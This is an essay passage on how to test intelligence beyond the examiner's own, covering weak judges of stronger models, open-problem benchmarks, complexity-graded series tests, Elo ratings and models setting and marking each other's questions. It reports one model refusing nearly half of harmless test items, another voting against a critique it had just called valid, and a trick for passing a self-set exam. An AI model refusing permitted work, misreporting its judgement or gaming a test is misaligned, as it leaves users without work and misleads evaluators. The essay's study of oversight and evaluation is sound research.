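Computer scientists have also found ways to check claims that have no short certificate. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has two balls that look identical to her, and a test-taker says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. A test-taker who is guessing has an even chance of being right each time, and so a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. This is a simple interactive proof, in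 which a weak verifier questions a far stronger prover. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several colleagues, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use such questioning to check any answer that a computer could find with a modest amount of memory, however long the search took. That includes who wins from a given position in many board games, on boards of any size. The problem must be exactly defined, and the prover may have to do an enormous amount of work. Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger debaters use a similar idea, but without a guarantee that the judge can detect a false claim.

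Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Wang argues that a judge who sees only a model's answers, and never the truth, can't put a useful limit on the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the judge, though the model's confidence is well founded in only one. The judge must give the same verdict in both, so at least one verdict is wrong. Wang says this holds however capable the judge is, which is too broad. In arithmetic, the question determines the correct answer, so the same answer can't be right in one situation and wrong in the other, and a judge who can multiply can check it. The proof applies to questions about facts that the judge can't find out.

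A weak marker can also accept wrong answers, which the original argument leaves out. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrated this with four-step programs. The researchers measured how often a candidate program gave the same output as a hidden target program. One marker ran the candidates, while the other had learned to judge them by surface features, such as which steps appeared next to each other.

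With one candidate program, both markers' choices matched about 8 per cent of the outputs. With 2,048 candidates, the marker that ran the programs picked programs that matched 83 per cent. The surface marker's choices improved until it had about 512 candidates, then got worse, and with 2,048 they matched only 10 per cent. A larger pool contains more programs that look right but aren't. In a larger version of this toy experiment, the surface marker's results levelled off instead of getting worse. But an exceptionally able test-taker resembles a large pool of candidates, because they can think of many answers and submit the one most likely to please the examiner.

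### A chess program that marked its betters

A marker who can't check the answers may still put the test-takers in the right order. In the best-known attempt, in 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, used a chess program called Crafty to rank the world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty searched 12 half-moves ahead in positions from the champions' title matches. For each position, the researchers subtracted the value Crafty gave the champion's move from the value it gave the move it rated highest. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference and came first.

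Critics objected that Crafty, searching only that far, was weaker than the champions. When it disagreed with one of them, the champion might well have been right.

Guid and Bratko's defence was essentially that the program's mistakes average out over many moves. A simple example shows when this works. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 70 positions out of 100. Player A finds it 60 per cent of the time and player B 50 per cent, whether or not the engine does. Where the engine is wrong, each of them happens to make the same wrong move 15 per cent of the time. They will agree with the engine this often:

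- A: 70 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.15 = 46.5 moves
- B: 70 × 0.50 + 30 × 0.15 = 39.5 moves

So the engine ranks them correctly, although it is far from perfect. But if B has the same habits as the engine, and plays the engine's wrong move in 40 per cent of the positions where the engine errs, B's total rises to 35 + 12 = 47 and B comes first. As with the exam, the order depends on who shares the marker's mistakes. A perfect player would agree with this engine on only 70 moves, and so would score lower than a copy of the engine, which would agree on all 100.

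In 2008 Guid and Bratko, with Aritz Pérez, repeated the analysis with Crafty searching 2 to 12 half-moves ahead. The ranking changed little, even though Crafty plays very poorly at the shallowest depths. This is a good answer to the complaint that Crafty was too weak, but it doesn't rule out a bias, because Crafty judges positions by the same rules of thumb at every depth. The researchers later got broadly similar rankings from stronger engines, which is better evidence, although engines of that period had much in common.

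People also disagreed about what the ranking measured, because Capablanca liked simple positions, in which any strong player makes fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this, but they used Crafty to decide how complicated each position was. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a weaker marker can rank stronger players over many decisions, but poor evidence that Capablanca was the strongest of them.

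A test for the most able person alive would have to rely on the marker much more than this. The champions made thousands of moves, and all of them knew the same game. With only 50 very hard questions, the marker's mistakes would be much less likely to average out.

### Questions that nobody has answered

If a marker can check answers without knowing them beforehand, examiners can set questions they can't answer themselves. Such a test has no answer key to leak, and its ceiling can be far above the ability of the people who wrote it.

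Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built one from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with unanswered questions on 80 sites and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | about 3,000,000 |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| After screening by AI models | 7,685 |
| After review by people | 500 |

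The rules kept questions that were at least two years old and had attracted plenty of interest but no answers. One model then tried to answer each remaining question, and another judged whether the question was clear, solvable and objective, and whether the attempted answer was likely to be right. The final 500 questions are mostly about science and technology, but some are about history, mythology or science fiction.

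A question can go unanswered without being hard, because the only person who knew the answer may never have seen it. The view counts make this less likely but don't rule it out, and Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved some of the questions elsewhere. Some questions in the set ask for the title of a novel that someone half remembers. Such a question may have gone unanswered because few people have read the book, and the person who asked can check an answer by opening a copy.

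Most of the other questions have no such easy check, so Nie and colleagues had AI models screen the answers. The models looked for factual and logical errors, judged each answer several times and voted. The researchers tested models' ability to judge answers on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. They found that as models improve, their accuracy at judging other models' answers rises faster than their accuracy at answering. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a marker can only recognise a correct answer it could have found itself.

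The screening is still often wrong. Nie and colleagues call their programs "validators" instead of "verifiers" because they are mainly meant to rule out bad answers, leaving people to confirm the rest. The best model's answers passed the screening on 75 of the 500 questions (15 per cent). When people began to check those answers, they found some correct ones.

Most of the 15 per cent may be false passes, so it shouldn't be read as a score. Suppose a model answers 10 of the 500 questions correctly, and the validators pass 80 per cent of right answers and 14 per cent of wrong ones. They would pass 8 right answers and about 69 wrong ones, which also comes to about 15 per cent. Only about one in ten of the passes would be correct. Harder questions make this worse, because the model gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

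Epoch AI avoided this problem by accepting only proofs in Lean. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, some deep and others merely neglected. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 that he thought were both important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026.

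Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Four solved none. The fifth, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 3 per cent, proving one conjecture and disproving another with a counterexample. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The original run cost about $20,000, and the further attempts brought the total to over $220,000.

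In repeated attempts, Astra disproved problem 74 all six times and proved problem 126 all four times, but it solved two of the other problems only once in three attempts. A model given a single attempt per problem could therefore gain or lose a few problems by luck, which is a large difference when the score is 2.

This test doesn't need a human marker as able as Astra, and nobody has to read the proofs to calculate the score. But having to write the proofs in Lean makes the task harder. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, in an 18-page proof. When others later translated the result into Lean, it came to 1.2 million lines of code, because the proof relied on a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model that found a proof like this might run out of money before it could write it in Lean, and would then score nothing for it.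 The benchmark measures the ability to both solve a problem and formalise the solution within the budget, so it can underrate a brilliant mathematician who is bad at formalising proofs.

The statements themselves could contain mistakes. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had AI models translate the other 18. Epoch AI says those 18 translations have passed its initial review, but that its staff aren't Lean experts and it is looking for outside reviewers.

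### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, the company said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Checking the manuscripts will take far longer than publishing them did. If each one took a specialist a week of full-time work, all 722 would take one person about 14 years. That estimate is optimistic for research mathematics, because journals often take many months to review a paper and must first find a specialist. The collection is so recent that outside mathematicians can hardly have confirmed more than a fraction of it.

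Lean greatly reduces the work of checking the manuscripts that have formal proofs, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text and that the result is new. For the other manuscripts, mathematicians have to read the arguments, and a long proof can look convincing but fail at one step. Models could help find errors, as they did in FrontierMath. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people may need a model's help to find errors in work at or beyond expert level.

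Even if every manuscript turned out to be correct, 722 wouldn't be a score, because OpenAI chose what to publish and a score has to include the failures too. Epoch AI's two out of 68 is a much smaller achievement, but it is a better measure of how often the model succeeds.

### What a test of checkable questions leaves out

The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers a weaker marker can confirm by a fixed procedure. These include factorisations, counterexamples, formal proofs, programs with thorough tests, and games such as chess, where an arbiter who plays badly can still recognise checkmate. They also include predictions, as long as the examiner can wait for the outcome. The organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, don't have to be good at predicting shapes themselves, because they compare the entries with shapes that laboratories have measured but not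 yet published.

Much of what people mean by intelligence falls outside this list. No procedure can confirm that a historian has the best explanation of a revolution, that a judge has read a constitution wisely or that a novel is good. As Yang and colleagues point out, tasks like creative writing may have several good outcomes, and which is better can depend on taste or on consequences years later. An examiner who is less able than the writer can judge only whether the work is convincing, and a clever writer can be convincing but wrong. Choosing which problem to work on is just as hard to mark, although it may be what separates a great scientist from a very good one.

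Leaving these abilities out of a test for people might not matter much, because someone who excels at checkable problems probably has good judgement too. But mental tests don't correlate strongly enough to show that the best prover of theorems is also the best at everything else.

The loss is more serious for machines. Reddy M and Karmakar observe that recent progress in language models has been concentrated in subjects where answers can be checked easily and reliably. In those subjects, developers can let a model attempt a huge number of problems, check the answers automatically and reinforce whatever worked. A test made only of checkable questions would therefore measure a machine on the tasks that are easiest to train it for, and the score would probably overstate its ability at everything else.

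## Can a test be built from mathematics instead of human questions?

A computer can generate test questions from a rule, rate their difficulty and mark the answers without a norm sample or an ingenious examiner. Researchers have built several such tests since 1998, mostly using series of letters or numbers. These tests are better suited than IQ tests to test-takers who are more able than the examiner. There is much less evidence that the scores reflect ability outside the test.

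### The shortest program

Most of these tests rely on a measure of complexity that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov described in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string (any row of symbols) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. For example, "01" repeated 500 times is 1,000 characters long, but this program in the language Python prints it with only 15:

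`print("01"*500)`

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short program can print with a loop. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

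Finding a short program for a string means finding its pattern, as number-series questions on IQ tests also require. Binet and his successors measured a question's difficulty by the share of people who solved it. But program length depends only on the string and the programming language, so an examiner can use it to rate the difficulty of a question that nobody has solved.

No method can find the shortest program for every string. An examiner could run programs in order of length and see which ones print the string, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A short program that has been running for a year might still print the string later, so the examiner can't rule it out.

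The computer scientist Leonid Levin got round this by adding a charge for running time. His measure, Kt, is the lowest value of this sum among all programs that print the string:

program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program takes)

An examiner can, in principle, calculate Kt. If a program that simply prints the string scores 60 bits, any better program must be shorter than 60 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps, so there are finitely many programs to check. Kt is also roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would take to find the program, so each extra bit doubles the search time.

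### Letter series graded by complexity

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin's measure to build the C-test. A computer worked through programs in a very simple language, and the cheapest program for each letter series set the difficulty of that series. Legg and Hutter reproduce some examples:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |

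The harder series alternates between two patterns, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e, g).

Any series can continue in more than one way, so the C-test makes simplicity part of the rules. It excludes a series if a program of about the same length as the shortest one predicts a different next letter. Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* that this excludes a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, but "one a, then each letter twice" continues it with d, and neither rule is clearly simpler.

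The examiner knows the answer because the computer generated the series from a program. The examiner can make a question harder by using a longer program, so the difficulty has no upper limit.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people's performance on the C-test correlated with both the calculated difficulty of the questions and their own IQ results, though it calls these findings preliminary. The findings suggest that the C-test measures something similar to an ordinary series test, which is reassuring but also shows how narrow the C-test is. Legg and Hutter mainly object that the test-taker only watches a pattern and predicts it, whereas success in the real world also requires acting.

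### A score across every possible game

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that covered acting as well as predicting. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here μ is an environment, meaning any game or situation that a computer could simulate. The agent acts, sees what happens and receives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across every such environment, giving simpler environments more weight.

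The weight halves with each extra bit of complexity. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, an 11-bit one 1/2,048 and a 30-bit one about a billionth. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments.

The score doesn't depend on how anyone else does, so the test needs no norm sample. It also gives low scores to systems that are good at only one thing. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue would get a high reward at chess and very little elsewhere.

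The formula is less suited to comparing two extremely able agents. Both would do almost perfectly in the simplest environments, which carry the most weight, and beating the other at one 30-bit game would add at most a billionth to the winner's score. Hernández-Orallo objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the measure. He prefers to grade a task by the complexity of its solution, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

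The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Legg and Hutter admit that the principle can fail. In one of their examples, a man points to $10 notes one at a time and hands each over if the player says "yes". In the 13th round, "yes" gets the player shot. They argue that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. That seems right for this game, but it doesn't show that a world deserves exactly twice the weight of one that is one bit more complex.

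### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. A tester has to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable and test the agent in a sample of environments.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test in 2010. It starts with short sessions in very simple environments, then moves to longer sessions in more complex environments if the agent does well, or to easier ones if it does badly. The examiner can stop at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's ability, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. In principle, the same test would suit a slow animal, a person or a machine far more capable than any person, because nobody has to guess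 the right level of difficulty beforehand.

Early trials were less encouraging. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) is part of a project that compared AI algorithms with people on simplified versions of the test. In one comparison, people did about as well as Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns which actions bring rewards. Q-learning can't follow a conversation or plan a journey, so the prototype evidently missed most of what makes people more capable.

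### When the test-taker finds a better answer

Program length is most useful when the test-taker is abler than the examiner. Suppose an examiner makes a list of 1,000 numbers by adding up the odd numbers: 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5, and so on. The examiner's program is:

```
s=0
for i in range(1,2000,2):s+=i;print(s)
```

The task is to write the shortest program that prints the same list. A test-taker notices that the numbers are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and submits:

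```
for i in range(1,1001):print(i*i)
```

The examiner's program has 42 characters, counting the line break, and the test-taker's has 33. The examiner may never have noticed that adding successive odd numbers gives the squares, but anyone can check the shorter program by running both, comparing the output and counting the characters. The test-taker therefore gets a higher score, whereas on an ordinary test an answer better than the one in the key can lose marks.

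A time limit would stop test-takers from submitting programs that run for years. A more basic problem is that nobody can generally prove that a given program is the shortest possible. Finding a shorter one proves only that the old one wasn't the shortest. If three brilliant test-takers all submit 33-character programs, the examiner can't tell whether a shorter program exists.

Longer and richer data leaves more room for improvement. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, originally rewarded people for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. Good compression requires predicting what comes next, which depends on grammar and knowledge of the world. Legg and Hutter estimated that the best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people about 1 bit. They were unsure whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general intelligence.

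Language models have since made that connection look stronger, because they begin by learning to predict text. But Hernández-Orallo notes that success at predicting text tracked models' abilities only in the early days. It is no longer a good measure, because developers now train models further, for example to reason.

### SuperARC

Hector Zenil and colleagues at King's College London made compression the basis of SuperARC, a test meant to detect superintelligence. It checks whether a model can find a short program that reproduces a sequence and predicts how it continues. The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's models, according to the college's press release, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025).

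The models mostly failed to find a pattern and returned a program that printed the sequence they were given. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team concluded that language models were far from general intelligence and recommended combining machine learning with symbolic methods like its own.

Printing the sequence verbatim is a failure only when a shorter program exists, though. In Python, `print("01"*2)` and `print("0101")` both have 13 characters, so using the pattern doesn't shorten the program. With five repetitions, the program that uses the pattern still has 13 characters, while the one that writes out the sequence has 19.

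Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, adds that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't exclude those with several reasonable continuations. He finds the printed answers unsurprising in such a narrow setting. The tested models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

### A weak examiner for strong models

Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test, published in October 2026, replaces the simple programming language with a small language model. The programs are instructions in English, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". The computer makes each question in several stages:

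1. A cheap model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule and runs it repeatedly to check that it gives the same series.
2. The computer lengthens the part of the series that test-takers will see until no rival rule of similar cost continues it differently.
3. A small reference model, Qwen3-14B, tries to continue the series with the help of short hints. The cheapest hint that works sets the difficulty.
4. The test-taker sees the series without a hint and has to give the next five terms.

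A hint's size in bits depends on how predictable its words are to the reference model. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits. As in Levin's measure, the total also includes a term for the length of the model's working.

One series begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". It cycles through Michelin stars, tastes and days, and the visible part includes only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" wasn't enough for Qwen3-14B, but "5 basic tastes" was. That hint accounted for 31.6 bits and the working for another 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits. Qwen3-14B without the hint went back to "sweet" instead of continuing with "umami", and the stronger models that took the test often made the same mistake. Twelve models, strong and weak, made three attempts each, and only 14 of the 36 attempts were right.

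The computer wrote 151 series, and 51 passed every check. The twelve models' success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Some of this could simply reflect the length of the original rule, since its number of characters had a correlation of −0.68 with success.

The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got 27 per cent of its attempts right on the ten series above 190 bits. So a small model can help set questions that a far stronger one usually fails. But ten series are too few to measure ability at that level precisely.

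Despite the checks, three of the 51 series had a simpler rule than the intended one. In one, the intended rule takes the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five terms shown are all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci numbers fit just as well. Hernández-Orallo found such cases partly because the models gave the same "wrong" answer. Removing the three series strengthened the correlation to −0.84.

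### Which machine sets the scale?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more generally the reference machine that runs it. One machine can imitate another with a translator program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the complexity of any string by no more than the length of a translator. That difference matters little for a string of a million bits. But a translator could easily take hundreds of bits, far more than the total complexity of many test questions.

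The choice of reference machine matters even more for universal intelligence. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that the ranking of agents is entirely subjective, because a contrived reference machine can bring almost any agent close to the maximum score. Nobody would choose such a machine honestly, but the mathematics doesn't determine which machine is natural.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis of the new C-test with two other reference models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, in place of Qwen3-14B. The difficulty of individual series sometimes changed a lot. One went from 12 bits with Qwen3-14B to 103 with Phi-4-reasoning, while another went from 66 to 8. Yet the three rankings of the twelve test-takers correlated at 0.92 or higher, presumably because such differences largely cancel out over many questions.

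That is reassuring for comparing models of very different strength, but it is weaker evidence about models of similar strength, or about test-takers quite unlike the reference models, which all learned from human text. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning also each had a small advantage on its own scale, because it more often failed the series it had graded as hard. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the reference models out of the ranking.

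### Solving the questions without being intelligent

A special-purpose program could do well on the original C-test. If the test's complexity grades are in bits, a blind search would need only around 2¹⁴, or 16,000, steps to solve a series graded 14. A laptop can do that almost instantly, so a program that only searched could beat most people.

Making a question harder doesn't necessarily make it better at ranking test-takers. An examiner could choose a secret 100-bit number and use it to scramble a series, as in encryption. The program that produces the series would be short, but finding it could require trying about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The question would be useless for ranking, because the smartest test-taker would have no better chance than the rest. To separate test-takers, a hard question needs a pattern that they can find faster by insight than by brute force.

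The new C-test makes blind search much less useful because its series also draw on things like chess openings and the months of the year. But this means it partly measures knowledge, as in the example of the fifth taste. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture, and wants later tests to use small games instead of series alone.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is how well an agent performs, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its technical weights, his formula for each task is roughly:

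skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The result is averaged over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of final skill, but the faster learner would score far higher under Chollet's formula.

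Universal intelligence partly addresses this objection, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But the measure doesn't deduct for prior knowledge, so a program that started with the right strategies for thousands of games would get full credit for them.

Chollet's formula is hard to apply because it also uses the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general, and because the tester must know what the system had already learned. Outsiders don't have that information for most commercial language models. An exceptional person's prior knowledge is no easier to measure.

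In practice, Chollet went back to questions written by people. He argues that a test should cover tasks that make sense to humans and assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. His ARC puzzles follow this approach. Hernández-Orallo objects that the puzzles don't actually use the mathematics, since people designed most of them by hand and their difficulty is based on how well humans do.

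### Do the scores predict anything else?

The best evidence comes from the new C-test. Ten of the twelve models it tested also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.87, and the two rankings at 0.76. This is promising, but with so few models the true correlation between the scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.97. The ten also range from cheap models to some of the strongest available, so almost any demanding test would rank them roughly correctly.

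The ranking near the top is less convincing. On the 71 series that passed the check for rival continuations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 52 per cent right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, got 57 per cent. Fable 5.1 had refused nearly half the attempts in an earlier run, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic series as attempts to get round them. Hernández-Orallo then let another model answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. That model seems to have supplied about two fifths of the replies, so the 52 per cent is not a score for Fable 5.1 alone.

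The Epoch index is built from tests, so the comparison is another case of test scores predicting other test scores. Hernández-Orallo doesn't compare the scores with how well the models write software or do research. Without a norm sample, even a very high score in bits wouldn't show how rare the ability is among people.

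## Can machines set and mark tests for one another?

Machines can set questions for one another and settle most disputes about the answers. The resulting rankings roughly match those of ordinary benchmarks. Researchers have tried this only with models whose work people can still mark, so nobody knows whether the rankings would stay accurate for models too advanced for people to mark.

### Ratings with no top mark

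Chess federations have long measured players without an answer key or a norm sample. Players meet one another, and the rules of the game decide who has won. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a formula for contests of this kind:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

It is the same as Rasch's formula, with an opponent in place of the question. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, now generally use the same curve in smaller units:

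expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 0.76. After each game, ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical setting, the stronger player here gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

The scale has no fixed top. Someone who scores 76 per cent against the champion gets a rating 200 points above the champion's, and a newcomer who scores 76 per cent against that player is rated another 200 points higher. Winning every game against weak opponents, like getting full marks on an easy test, sets no upper limit on a player's strength, but playing somebody stronger can fix that. A rating also doesn't depend on the number of players rated. Adding 100,000 copies of a weak model would raise the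 best model's IQ but not its lead in rating points.

A single rating per player works only if the results are consistent. If A scores 76 per cent against B, and B scores 76 per cent against C, the formula gives A a lead of 400 points over C and an expected score of 91 per cent. If C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can fit all three results.

Chess also has a ceiling of its own. The best chess programs draw nearly all their games against one another from the normal starting position. Suppose one program plays perfectly and its rival makes a losing mistake in one game out of 50. The perfect program wins that game and draws the other 49, so it scores 51 per cent:

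400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49) ≈ 7 points

No program can play better than perfectly, so none can get more than about 7 points ahead of this rival by playing it. Even a 7-point lead is hard to detect. The perfect program would win about four games in 200, but if two equally good programs played four decisive games, one of them would win all four about one time in eight.

Tournament organisers now start many games from lopsided positions and have each program play both sides. This produces more wins, but two perfect players would still tie, because each would win from the better side or both games would be drawn. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. Two perfect draughts players would therefore have equal ratings even if one were far more intelligent.

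A contest can avoid this ceiling only if it gets harder as the players improve. Letting the players write the questions is one way to do this.

### AI's First Exam

*Measuring ASI*, a blog essay from February 2026, proposes that machines should test people. People have always tested children, animals and computers on things that people already know. A machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same to them, in what the essay calls "AI's First Exam". It would count as superintelligent if it could write a test that meets three conditions:

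- No person can answer the questions, including experts with search engines, spreadsheets and other AI models.
- People can easily check and understand the answers once they see them.
- The machine has the answers.

An unsolved mathematical conjecture would make a good question, with a proof or a counterexample as the certificate.

Unfortunately, a very short program can meet all three conditions. It picks two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits each and multiplies them, and the problem is to find the two primes from the product. An ordinary laptop can create such a problem in seconds. No publicly known method would let people recover the primes in a lifetime, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. The program succeeds because it starts with the answer, not because it is intelligent.

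A hash function would do just as well. It turns any text into a short string of characters, and if the function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. A commenter on *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post about the exam, was tempted to raise this objection. Another pointed out that people can also write problems that are hard to solve but have simple solutions, such as the "Jewish problems" that examiners at Moscow State University used in Soviet times to keep Jewish applicants out. The post's author replied that it is much harder to baffle experts who have time and computers than applicants in an oral exam, which seems right.

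On 23 February, *Measuring ASI* gained a fourth condition: the machine must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. An examiner could check this by giving the questions to a fresh copy of the machine. A copy that doesn't know the secret primes can't factor their product better than people can, so the condition rules out the trick.

Some tricks would still work, because two copies of a model tend to make the same choices. If one copy asks "What number am I thinking of?", the other may well guess it when no person could. A reader of the essay suggested that a different AI should be able to solve the problem, which is safer. Showing that no person can answer a question is also hard, since many experts have to try and fail. The exam can only be passed or failed, so it wouldn't rank two machines that both passed.

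The essay's author tried the exam on two models, and neither came close to passing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question was to find a 20-word sentence it had made up. The words' initials had to spell the start of a quotation from Alan Turing, the letters' Scrabble values had to add up to 204, and the character codes (the numbers that computers use for letters and spaces) had to add up to 14,048. Many other sentences probably fit these rules. Gemini's own sentence adds up to 14,016 because it begins with a capital "M", and Gemini used the code for a small one. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule, but the first word broke the rule it then gave.

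Newer models are much better at mathematics. *What AI scores* suggests that some results from July 2026, such as a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture (a claim about polynomials), already meet the exam's standard. But people had posed that problem long before, so solving it is evidence that a machine can answer open questions, not that it can write an exam. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark tests the ability to answer open questions more systematically.

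### Right until somebody finds a mistake

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, have AI models write questions for one another and look for mistakes in the answers. An answer counts as right if no rival can prove that it contains a specific error. A person may be unable to check a 50-page proof but still be able to see that one step in it doesn't follow. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, therefore asks for evidence that an answer is wrong instead of evidence that it is right:

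1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models look for faults. If any of them shows that the question is badly posed or that the author's answer is wrong, the organisers drop the question.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
4. The author either accepts the answer or points to a specific error, with evidence such as a counterexample or a wrong line of algebra. It can also object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check.
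5. The two models argue for up to five turns each, and models not involved in the dispute vote. If they disagree, people decide.

Without the last kind of objection in step 4, a model could protect its answers from criticism by making them unreadable.

The results give each model two ratings, one for answering and one for setting questions. They come from an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

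P(answer survives) = 1/(1 + e^−(answerer's strength − author's strength − question's extra difficulty))

Step 2 stops models from asking questions they can't answer, but it wouldn't stop the secret primes trick, because the model that sets the question can answer it correctly. The trick would raise that model's rating for setting questions, but it would do little harm to the ratings for answering, since every other model would fail the question and it wouldn't separate them. Marro and colleagues warn against treating the question-setting rating as a measure of an ability that matters outside the contest.

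The experiment covered eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model was asked to write one question in each area, 352 in all, and had up to five attempts to make each one valid. The other seven models then answered each valid question. The four strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, wrote a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 8 of the 44. That left 1,897 contests between a question's writer and an answerer, and the answerer won 65 per cent of them.

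People had to settle only 61 disputes. In one example, an answer used the name "trace norm" for what textbooks call the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A judge can check that without following the rest of the answer. The answering model wrote that it had made a mistake. GPT-3.5, which was on the panel, wrote that the criticism was valid but then voted against it.

The ratings were stable. Marro and colleagues calculated them from four fifths of the questions and used them to predict the results on the rest. The predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always predicting that the answerer would win.

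The ratings for answering also correlated at between 0.82 and 0.85 with scores in three mathematics contests. Almost any mathematics test would have given a similar result, because in all three contests the four strongest models scored above 80 per cent and the other four below 30 per cent. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have a correlation of 0.76 on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can separate strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

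### Could weaker judges settle the disputes?

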